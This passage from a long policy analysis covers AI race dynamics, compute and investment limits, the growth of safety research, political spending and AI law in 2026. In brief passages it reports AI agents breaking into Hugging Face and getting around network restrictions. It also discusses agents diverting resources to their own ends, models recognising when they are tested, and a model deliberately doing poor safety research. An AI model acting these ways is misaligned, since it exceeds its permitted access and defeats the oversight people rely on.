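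Agreements between countries face a similar time limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that rival countries can sustain a pause if neither loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement. As compute grows, a country that secretly resumes work reaches the old frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months.

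### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead.

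In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Such tools would make it possible to slow every developer, which, judging by the models, would achieve far more than one company stopping.

OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed parts of their work that summer without waiting for each other. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent got around its network restrictions, and it shelved the release of a new model,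 GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that developers can hold back despite competition. But the pauses followed failures, and much of the damage from another failure would have fallen on the company responsible. A developer has a strong selfish reason to avoid breaking into somebody else's computers again, and less reason to delay over a danger that nobody has yet seen and that would mostly harm other people. Most of the pauses also lasted weeks, while the restraint in Gan's models lasts years.

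Developers' statements went further than their actions. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei also thinks that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely.

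*Who Can Say No?* argues that each company can slow down only itself, and that its funding depends on moving fast. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, so it needs its revenue to grow quickly. Still, rivals have accepted checks on each other before, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

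On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord would leave the race as fast as before, because each company would gain just as much from arriving first. It could still reduce risk if it led companies to do more safety work. In the racing model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, even though companies respond by racing harder. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the probability to 4 per cent. The model does not cover how well the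 audits work, so auditors who find a dangerous fault before release could help more than these figures suggest.

### Whether only a few developers matter

Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, so a sceptic can reasonably say that hundreds of small developers make little difference to a race they cannot enter. In race models with public information, the gap between the leader and its closest rival matters most, and a company five years behind hardly affects that gap.

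Yet a dangerous race doesn't require many developers. Two are enough in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in Gan's model two laboratories face a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. Smaller developers can also narrow the gap between the two leading companies by publishing techniques that the second uses to catch up with the first. The cost of frontier compute is therefore a good reason to doubt that fifty developers are racing each other, but it isn't a good reason to doubt that a few are.

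The severity of the unilateralist's curse depends on how many developers can use a particular technique. There may be five if the technique needs a giant data centre, but thousands if it works by further training an open model on rented chips. In the second case, the high cost of building frontier models offers no protection.

### Whether customers and courts enforce care

Careless companies can lose customers and lawsuits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can pressure developers to take risks but says it does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can counteract that pressure. For example, a bank will not knowingly give an agent that steals access to its accounts. If buyers can tell which systems are reliable, developers may compete to make theirs safer.

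Buyers have the most reason to punish failures that they can see and that hurt them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models companies that hand resources to AI agents. An agent that diverts those resources to its own ends costs its company income, so the company has a reason to care. But when many agents divert resources, a loss that hits all companies at once becomes more likely, and each investor may ignore the part of that loss that falls on others. The danger of such a loss lowers the expected return on useful work more than it lowers the score the agents pursue. This makes diversion relatively more attractive to the agents, so market discipline weakens as the shared danger grows.

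Courts have a similar limit. If a developer worth one trillion dollars causes ten trillion dollars of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accident. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to hear the case. Customers and courts are therefore likely to make developers more careful about everyday failures and accidents they can afford to pay for, but much less so about the rare disasters the argument is mainly about.

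### The danger of having fewer developers

Having only one developer would end the race, and in the earlier example that developer would use the dangerous technique only 5 per cent of the time, but it would also bring dangers that these models leave out. A company with systems far ahead of everyone else's could gain great power over its customers and even over governments, and a few people inside it might control how it used that power. Customers who distrusted it would have no alternative. Its mistakes could also last longer if no competitor had the means or motive to expose them.

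Attempts to slow development can increase this concentration even if nobody intends it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. For example, a company with billions in revenue can afford expensive audits more easily than a new one with forty staff. Established companies that support such rules may sincerely fear AI and also gain from keeping others out.

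This is a serious objection to reducing the number of developers, but a weaker one to a rule that changes how they behave. Gan's common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent while keeping all three laboratories, whereas going from three racing laboratories to two lowers it only to 53 per cent. Such a rule would need limits, because companies that meet to agree on a safe pace could also agree to raise prices. Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though this alone would not prove that an exemption from competition law was harmless.

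## Whether early growth brings danger sooner or uses up later growth

If researchers find a dangerous technique in 2030 rather than 2035, the world has five fewer years to prepare. The opposing view is that early growth also uses up some later growth, which would have come at a worse time. Both effects can be real, so much of the disagreement is about how large each one is.

### Losing time now and gaining it later

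In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture warns against trying to prevent an overhang by drawing as much ability as possible out of existing AI systems. Conjecture also doubts that somebody else would soon have done the same work anyway, because markets use up opportunities only when well-informed people compete for them, and few machine-learning researchers work at the cutting edge.

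Grace gives an example of an opportunity that went unused for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She lists a general fall in AI funding as one way to slow dangerous AI, and thinks the first guess on whether to slow it should be a strong "probably". She also lists arguments she has heard against slowing down, including that faster progress is smoother and that safety research is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive.

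Paul Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued for the rival view, that early growth uses up later growth, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was defending the publication of test results for AI agents, even though it might attract investment in agents. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, he argued, the neglected work would be "dry tinder" that developers would rush through once they saw its value. Doing it early would leave less to do later. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day, progress would later slow by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

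Christiano also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers can then study real failures and governments pay more attention. If losing one day now adds c days to that later period, and each of those days is worth v times as much as a day now, the gain equals the loss when c × v = 1. His guesses of c = 0.5 and v = 2 meet that condition exactly. If c were only 0.1, v would have to be 10.

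This argument can't apply to every kind of growth. Speeding up all parts of AI research by a day brings everything forward by a day, so the average amount given back must be zero. Christiano expected a positive amount from neglected work on software and a clearly negative one from more and better chips. The boom has involved both. If developers buy every available AI chip, their next increase in compute has to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. But the developers' money also helps pay for those factories, and high salaries draw students into the field. Both make later growth easier.

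In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the effect of early investment depends on whether investment reaches its maximum before AI progress takes off. If it does, investing earlier doesn't change the takeoff's top speed. If AI progress takes off first, more investment makes the takeoff much faster.

Christiano thinks risk would have been lower if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on more but worse computers. Spending could not have grown much from there, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. In a 2023 discussion, however, he said that acceleration had done more harm than good since about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. So even his version of the overhang argument does not justify most of the boom, though it does imply that the harm is smaller than it first appears.

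### How much a gradual approach is worth

People and institutions do not speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an imagined twentieth century that runs ten times as fast, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

A sudden increase can also ruin other people's plans. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* points out that the United States built eight times as many warships in four years of war as in the whole prewar period. The commenter thinks Japan would never have attacked if America had built ships more steadily. That is speculation, but it illustrates how a country can misjudge a rival whose unused resources are much larger than its current forces.

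An overhang is less dangerous if developers cannot use it quickly. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that safety researchers lose no working time if using up the overhang takes at least as long as the gradual progress it replaces. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks it might take long because developers must test many applications in the real world to learn from their failures, which requires people willing to use unreliable systems. Such testing would slow the development of a travel-booking agent more than that of an agent that does mathematics.

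Gradual progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Removing an overhang might lengthen such a transition from a few months to a few years, but three years is still a short time to write and enforce an international treaty.

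The boom has not removed the overhang in chips either. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an older hope that the smartest AI systems would always need nearly all of the world's computing power, so no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. The page calls this "a pretty bad argument". The hope has also proved wrong, since the largest developers' research uses less than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and companies could switch much of the rest to a new technique.

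### Limits on growth

If capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kept growing by 77 per cent a year from the 725 billion dollars planned for 2026, it would reach 7.1 trillion dollars in 2030. That is 6 or 7 per cent of current world output, which is somewhat more than 100 trillion dollars a year. By 2036 the four companies would be spending 219 trillion dollars a year, far more than the world now produces.

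The growth rate must therefore fall, but spending could still reach 7 trillion dollars by 2030. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, 2025, last revised October 2026), Benjamin Todd notes that frontier developers earn about 100 billion dollars a year and that this revenue has more than tripled every year for over four years. If the trend continued, they would earn about 10 trillion dollars in 2030. A four-year trend is weak evidence for another hundredfold increase, but it means we can't rule out such spending on financial grounds alone.

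Chips may be a tighter limit. TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips, which take up about half of its most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours. Production of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole by taking capacity from other products, mainly mobile phones. Because AI chips already use about half, their share can double only once more. After that, TSMC needs new factories, and these need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. From 2029, ASML might be able to supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20 per cent a year. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.5, each year, compared with three to five recently.

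AI chips may also use 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would use 40 per cent. Companies could pay two or three times the usual price for power, because power is a small part of the cost of running AI. TSMC spent only 150 billion dollars on new chipmaking capacity in five years and could spend much more if its customers earned trillions. These limits will probably slow growth but not stop it.

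The supply of trained people will probably last a little longer. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s. A field of 100,000 capabilities researchers that doubled every two years from 2026 would have 12.8 million by 2040. Progress that used to take two years might take three to five if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if workforce growth slows too.

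### A breakthrough in two phases of growth

Suppose a breakthrough needs an unknown amount of research input (compute and people together), and each doubling of input has a 5 per cent chance of being enough. The yearly chance of a breakthrough is then 7.8 per cent if input triples every year, but 3 per cent if it grows by half every year. The chance therefore falls when the boom ends, even though AI research is using more people and chips than ever. This is why Todd thinks powerful AI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fastest.

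The result depends on each doubling having the same chance of success, which makes sense if ideas get steadily harder to find. If every researcher instead had the same fixed chance of success each year, the field's yearly chance would depend on its size and keep rising after 2030. AI research probably lies somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours observes that new sources of progress, such as reasoning models, have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances about every ten. That record is too short to show whether the field has to keep growing to maintain this rate.

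The table uses the same example to compare early growth with late growth. Input either triples each year until the end of 2030 and then grows by 50% a year, or grows by 50% a year until then and triples each year afterwards.

| | Fast growth first | Slow growth first |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the end of 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) | 81 | 5 |
| Input at the end of 2034 | 410 | 410 |
| Chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 | 28% | 11% |
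| Chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2034 | 36% | 36% |
| Time taken for input to rise from 81 to 410 | 4 years | 1.5 years |

Early growth brings some of the danger forward but does not change the total chance by 2034. If the dangerous technique needs an input of 50, the world reaches it in mid-2030 with fast growth first and in early 2033 with slow growth first, about two and a half years later. If the technique needs an input of 400, both paths reach it at almost the same time, but researchers have four years to study the systems that come just before it with fast growth first, compared with a year and a half with slow growth first.

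But growth may not speed up after the slow start. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause, and puts the likely outcome between them. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause, and in the other they resume at the old rate and never catch up. If growth in the slow case never sped up, input at the end of 2034 would be only 26, and the chance of a breakthrough by then would be 21 per cent instead of 36 per cent. The overhang argument is therefore strong only if somebody would have spent the money soon anyway.

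A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a related objection. If progress is exponential and capabilities suddenly double, they stay twice as high as they would have been, and the deadline comes one doubling time sooner, with no later slowdown to make up for it. Christiano's argument works only if early growth brings a limit on later growth closer, and chip production may be such a limit.

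### How much a slowdown in compute would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the delay using METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model completes half the time. In their model, compute helps directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that improve methods:

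growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent, and r is the returns to research. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share training methods but use different amounts of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

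They then applied OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, rather than 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven.

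Whitfill and colleagues' dates already look too late. They started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but 80,000 Hours reports that it has doubled about every four months since 2024 and had passed 16 hours by September 2026. From 16 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in about two years even at the older, slower rate. Their formula, which relies on compute, also can't easily explain the faster doubling, because OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, not far from its earlier growth rate. 80,000 Hours credits reinforcement learning for the speedup. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress, as the model predicts, but a new technique can evidently offset some of the effect.

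### Whether AI researchers could remove the slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main forecast that progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the number of researchers. This assumption rules out rapid progress driven by AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips. Other forecasters expect AI labour to arrive just as money, chips and people run short. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed in 2023 that better software had driven about half of AI progress in the previous five years. He thought software might improve ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research, unless bottlenecks prevented this.

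A version of the formula that includes research labour gives a rough idea of how much AI labour would be needed to offset slower growth in compute. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use estimates in which labour has about twice the weight of compute in finding new methods and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. On these estimates, if compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon would grow at about 39 per cent of its former rate. Research labour would have to grow about twelvefold a year to make up the whole difference.

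According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and would make them 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continued. At that rate, their productivity would roughly triple each year. Combined with staff growth of 1.6-fold, this would restore the time horizon's growth to about 74 per cent of its former rate. That figure is generous, because programming is only part of research and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily.

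AI labour could therefore remove much, but not all, of the slowdown. It would also weaken the case for early growth, because if AI systems can keep progress going after growth in people and money runs out, there may be no slow period in which the world regains the time it lost earlier.

### If investment collapsed

Growth could also end abruptly. In one scenario described by 80,000 Hours, AI becomes excellent at well-defined tasks but stays poor at long, messy ones, so revenue stops growing. Open models catch up, profits shrink, and developers find it harder to pay for the next round of research.

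Unlike earlier collapses, the investment slump of 2022 and 2023 largely spared capabilities research. Britain cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers failed in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s many people thought AI was dead, yet ideas from the 1970s and 1980s later helped produce deep learning.

Computers had kept improving while the field was unpopular. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two graphics chips made for video games. AlexNet made errors on about 15 per cent of images in a leading competition, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best entry. This jump is probably the clearest case of an overhang in AI's history, and it suggests low investment can make the next advance more sudden. It did no obvious harm, because the systems were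 still weak.

A collapse today would leave behind chips made for AI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs 38 billion dollars up front and 0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's figures. An owner who spreads the up-front cost over five years must earn about 8.5 billion a year to break even. If the owner went bankrupt, a buyer who paid almost nothing for the data centre would profit from any rent above 0.9 billion a year. Rents could then fall by almost 90 per cent, and a university with an unchanged budget could run about nine times as many experiments. A collapse might therefore slow the largest training runs while making it easier for small groups to find and use dangerous techniques.

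A war over Taiwan would raise chip prices and make compute much harder for small groups to get. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips, though developers could keep using the chips they had. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25 per cent.

After a collapse, some researchers would leave for finance or ordinary software work, especially those who had recently joined for the pay. But they would keep their skills and could return much faster than universities could train replacements. Neolabs without revenue would suffer first, while Anthropic's customers already cover almost all of its running costs. The number of organisations might therefore fall faster than the number of researchers, which would make techniques easier to control for a while.

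### Forecasts that depend on input growth

According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects an "automated coder" between 2027 and 2030, and AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Its forecast allows for a gradual slowdown in the growth of compute. If AI can take over AI research before the slowdown becomes severe, limits on chips and people will have much less effect on when AI surpasses human experts. But the philosopher Toby Ord has given reasons to doubt that human-level AI will arrive before 2030, and Ege Erdil has argued that it may take several decades.

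Todd gives a 40 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, and a 30 per cent chance that progress slows first and such AI arrives before 2036. The remaining 30 per cent covers all other outcomes, including decades of useful but limited systems. He assumes no major pause and says each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points.

If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029, Todd's figures imply a chance of about 16 per cent a year in that period. If nothing has happened by then, they imply about 11 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. On these numbers, the yearly risk is highest while inputs are growing fastest, but most of it remains after growth slows.

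## Whether safety work and oversight keep up

The argument's last premise is that safety work and oversight do not grow enough to cancel the effect of a larger field. Both have grown quickly, but from a very small base, and whether they are keeping up depends on what they are compared with.

### Counting safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, up from 300 in 2022, and the rest worked on policy, regulation and advocacy. The author listed as many safety organisations as possible and guessed the number of staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

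The 2025 list includes more organisations than the 2022 one, so part of the rise comes from wider counting. A rough check using only the 2025 list shows 1.6-fold growth, from 386 FTEs at technical organisations that already existed in 2022 to a total of 604 in 2025. But this leaves out growth within organisations, because it assumes that each one had its present staff from the day it opened. Technical staff at these organisations probably grew between 1.6-fold and 2-fold.

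The count leaves out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, people who split their time, and most Chinese groups. Conference papers suggest that it misses a lot of people. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by a forum user called root (2025), reports that 1,512 papers submitted to ICLR for 2026, or 7.7 per cent, fell mainly under alignment, fairness and safety. Much fairness work has little to do with catastrophic risk, but most machine-learning papers have several authors, so far more than 600 people must do some research of this kind.

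The list also looks low for the big developers. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a more recent estimate, by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Glass.ai searched online profiles and company websites, and counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, and declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that safety work is spread across its main teams.

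Nobody seems to have repeated the full count for 2026. Replacing the list's 105 technical and policy staff at these companies with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the total to nearly 1,400, though the two definitions differ.

### Has the gap widened?

The table compares growth over the same three years. The ICLR figures are for the 2023 and 2026 conferences, whose authors submitted their papers in autumn 2022 and autumn 2025. The 2023 figure comes from Root and the 2026 figure from ICLR.

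| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 300 | 600 | 2-fold | 26% |
| Corporate AI investment (billions of dollars) | 253 | 582 | 2.3-fold | 32% |
| All safety staff | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75-fold | 40% |
| ICLR submissions | 4,955 | 19,525 | 3.9-fold | 58% |

Total safety staff grew faster than investment, while technical safety staff grew slightly slower. Both groups grew much more slowly than ICLR submissions, but submissions have grown faster than the number of researchers. The growth in investment depends heavily on the starting year, and was 2.9-fold from the low point in 2023. A reader of the safety count estimated that capabilities staff grew by 30 to 40 per cent a year, or 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold over three years, which is close to the growth in safety staff.

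Headcounts therefore don't clearly show that the ratio of safety work to capabilities work has worsened. Spending is stronger evidence that it has, since OpenAI's research budget grew about 2.5-fold in 2025 alone.

Risk could grow even if the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers stayed constant. Suppose capabilities researchers produce 100 new techniques a year and safety researchers can examine 20 of them properly, so 80 go unexamined. If both groups grow tenfold, 800 go unexamined, and developers have ten times as many chances to adopt something dangerous that nobody has checked.

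This example is too pessimistic if safety researchers find methods that work for many techniques at once. A good way to monitor agents could protect every developer that uses it, and a larger safety field would probably find one sooner. The source of the safety count also suggests that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem, and gives the Human Genome Project, with roughly 3,000 researchers, as an example. That is encouraging about the number of people needed, but AI safety researchers study systems that developers replace every few months, whereas the genome stayed the same throughout the project.

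Results matter more than staff numbers, though they are harder to measure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said before its 2026 edition that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he gives the example of hacking, where models have become useful to hackers far faster than developers have learned to detect and block such use. The safety report also warns that testing models before release is becoming harder, because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

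### How much money goes into safety

The leading developers do not publish their safety budgets, so any estimate of total safety spending is partly a guess. Grant-makers are more open about their spending. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about 40 million dollars for technical safety research over the following five months. By comparison, OpenAI's research and development cost about 53 million dollars a day that year.

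If each of the 600 technical safety researchers cost 400,000 dollars a year, including compute and overheads, the field would cost roughly 240 million dollars a year. That is about 1 per cent of the 25 billion dollars that the five largest developers may have spent on research compute in 2025, and 0.04 per cent of all corporate AI investment. The second comparison is misleading because most of that investment did not pay for research. The 1 per cent figure may also be too low, since safety teams at large developers can use their employers' chips.

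Companies can also quickly withdraw funding for safety research. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, after which outsiders could not easily tell how much computing power safety researchers received.

### What safety work gains from the boom

A growing AI industry supports safety research partly by attracting people to it. Organisations founded in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, employed 243 of the 604 technical staff on the 2025 list. Some of those people would surely have entered the field without the boom, but it is unlikely that most would have done so in the same three years. Short fellowships also train many junior researchers, but experienced supervisors are much scarcer, so more applicants do not immediately lead to more research.

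The boom also gives safety researchers better material to study. A university group can examine the internal workings of an open model that cost millions of dollars to train, and researchers can use real failures to decide which problems to work on.

Company budgets grow as well. Glass.ai estimated that about 3.4 per cent of staff at the four developers worked on safety. The share among researchers is higher, at about a tenth if a third of employees did research. If the 3.4 per cent share stayed constant, a company that hired 1,000 people would add 34 safety staff and 966 others, so safety work would increase without closing the gap.

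### Automating safety research

AI systems could enlarge the safety workforce much faster than hiring could. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, cases in which a model behaved differently from what its developers intended. This is direct evidence that AI can do useful safety work, though it comes from Anthropic's own research. But mitigation makes a failure rarer or milder and may leave its cause in place. Someone also had to identify these failures first, and reducing a known, measurable fault is easier for an AI system than finding one nobody has noticed.

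Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now runs alignment research at Anthropic, wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a system far more intelligent than any human. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can already write code for alignment research with some human supervision. The plan's weak point is that a model with bad goals might deliberately do poor safety research, and people who relied on it because the work was too difficult for them might not notice.

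Automation also speeds up capabilities research, so its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities depends on which gains more. If AI could do 60 per cent of capabilities tasks and 40 per cent of safety tasks without supervision, each capabilities researcher could do 2.5 times as much as before, and each safety researcher 1.7 times as much. A field with 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher would then behave as if the ratio were 150 to one. Capabilities research seems likely to gain more at first, because a faster or cheaper model is easy to recognise, whereas a test that finds no deception may have missed it. Developers could reverse this by giving automated safety research a larger share of their compute.

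### What safety work loses to it

The boom also draws people out of safety work. Researchers who have tested AI agents know a good deal about how to train them. There are no good figures on how many safety researchers move into capabilities research, but there are individual cases. In April 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch AI, which the safety count includes, announced Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents.

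Outside critics can also become employees. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that several economists and philosophers left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as many professors. Academics who join a company may learn more and have more influence there, but they are less free to criticise it in public. A headcount of safety researchers would not reflect this loss of independence.

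Safety results can make products more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Work on reliability is probably the most common example today. A method that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent safer, but it also lets the customer give it harder work with less supervision. The method still reduces risk if the new work is harmless, but companies will spend more on this kind of safety research than on dangers that customers never see.

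### Political spending

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on politics, mostly in the United States. Much of the election money went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to federal candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

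AI super PACs spent 79 million dollars on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about twice what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for technical safety research. Some of these groups oppose regulation, but Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about 15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

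The Leading the Future network achieved little for its money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggests that the networks had noticed the public's hostility to AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested.

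State elections and lobbying attract less attention. Meta set aside 65 million dollars for state races, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company also spent 5.9 million dollars on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) cites a watchdog's finding that lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61 per cent in a year, to about 7.5 million dollars for the quarter. The amounts in their own filings total 5.79 million dollars, because the companies use different accounting methods.

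Public First's spending shows that a campaigner quoted by Infobae exaggerates in saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Some lobbying could also help companies coordinate on safety. For example, OpenAI discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. But the industry can afford to fight over the details of a law for years after most voters have stopped paying attention.

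### Laws with legal force

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

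New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out that these audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but the government has intervened anyway. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and Hashim reports that officials were to approve early customers one by one. This is strong oversight, but companies cannot know in advance what standard they must meet, and another administration could end it.

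The Trump administration has tried to override state laws with executive actions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. According to the civil liberties group EPIC, the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The change matters more as a sign that a lawsuit can weaken a rule before a judge rules than for its effect on catastrophic risk, since Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination in automated decisions.

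Federal law may change after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would set national rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors first proposed barring states from adding requirements in these areas, but one sponsor now wants to keep stronger state laws in force. The president could still veto any bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of new laws uncertain.

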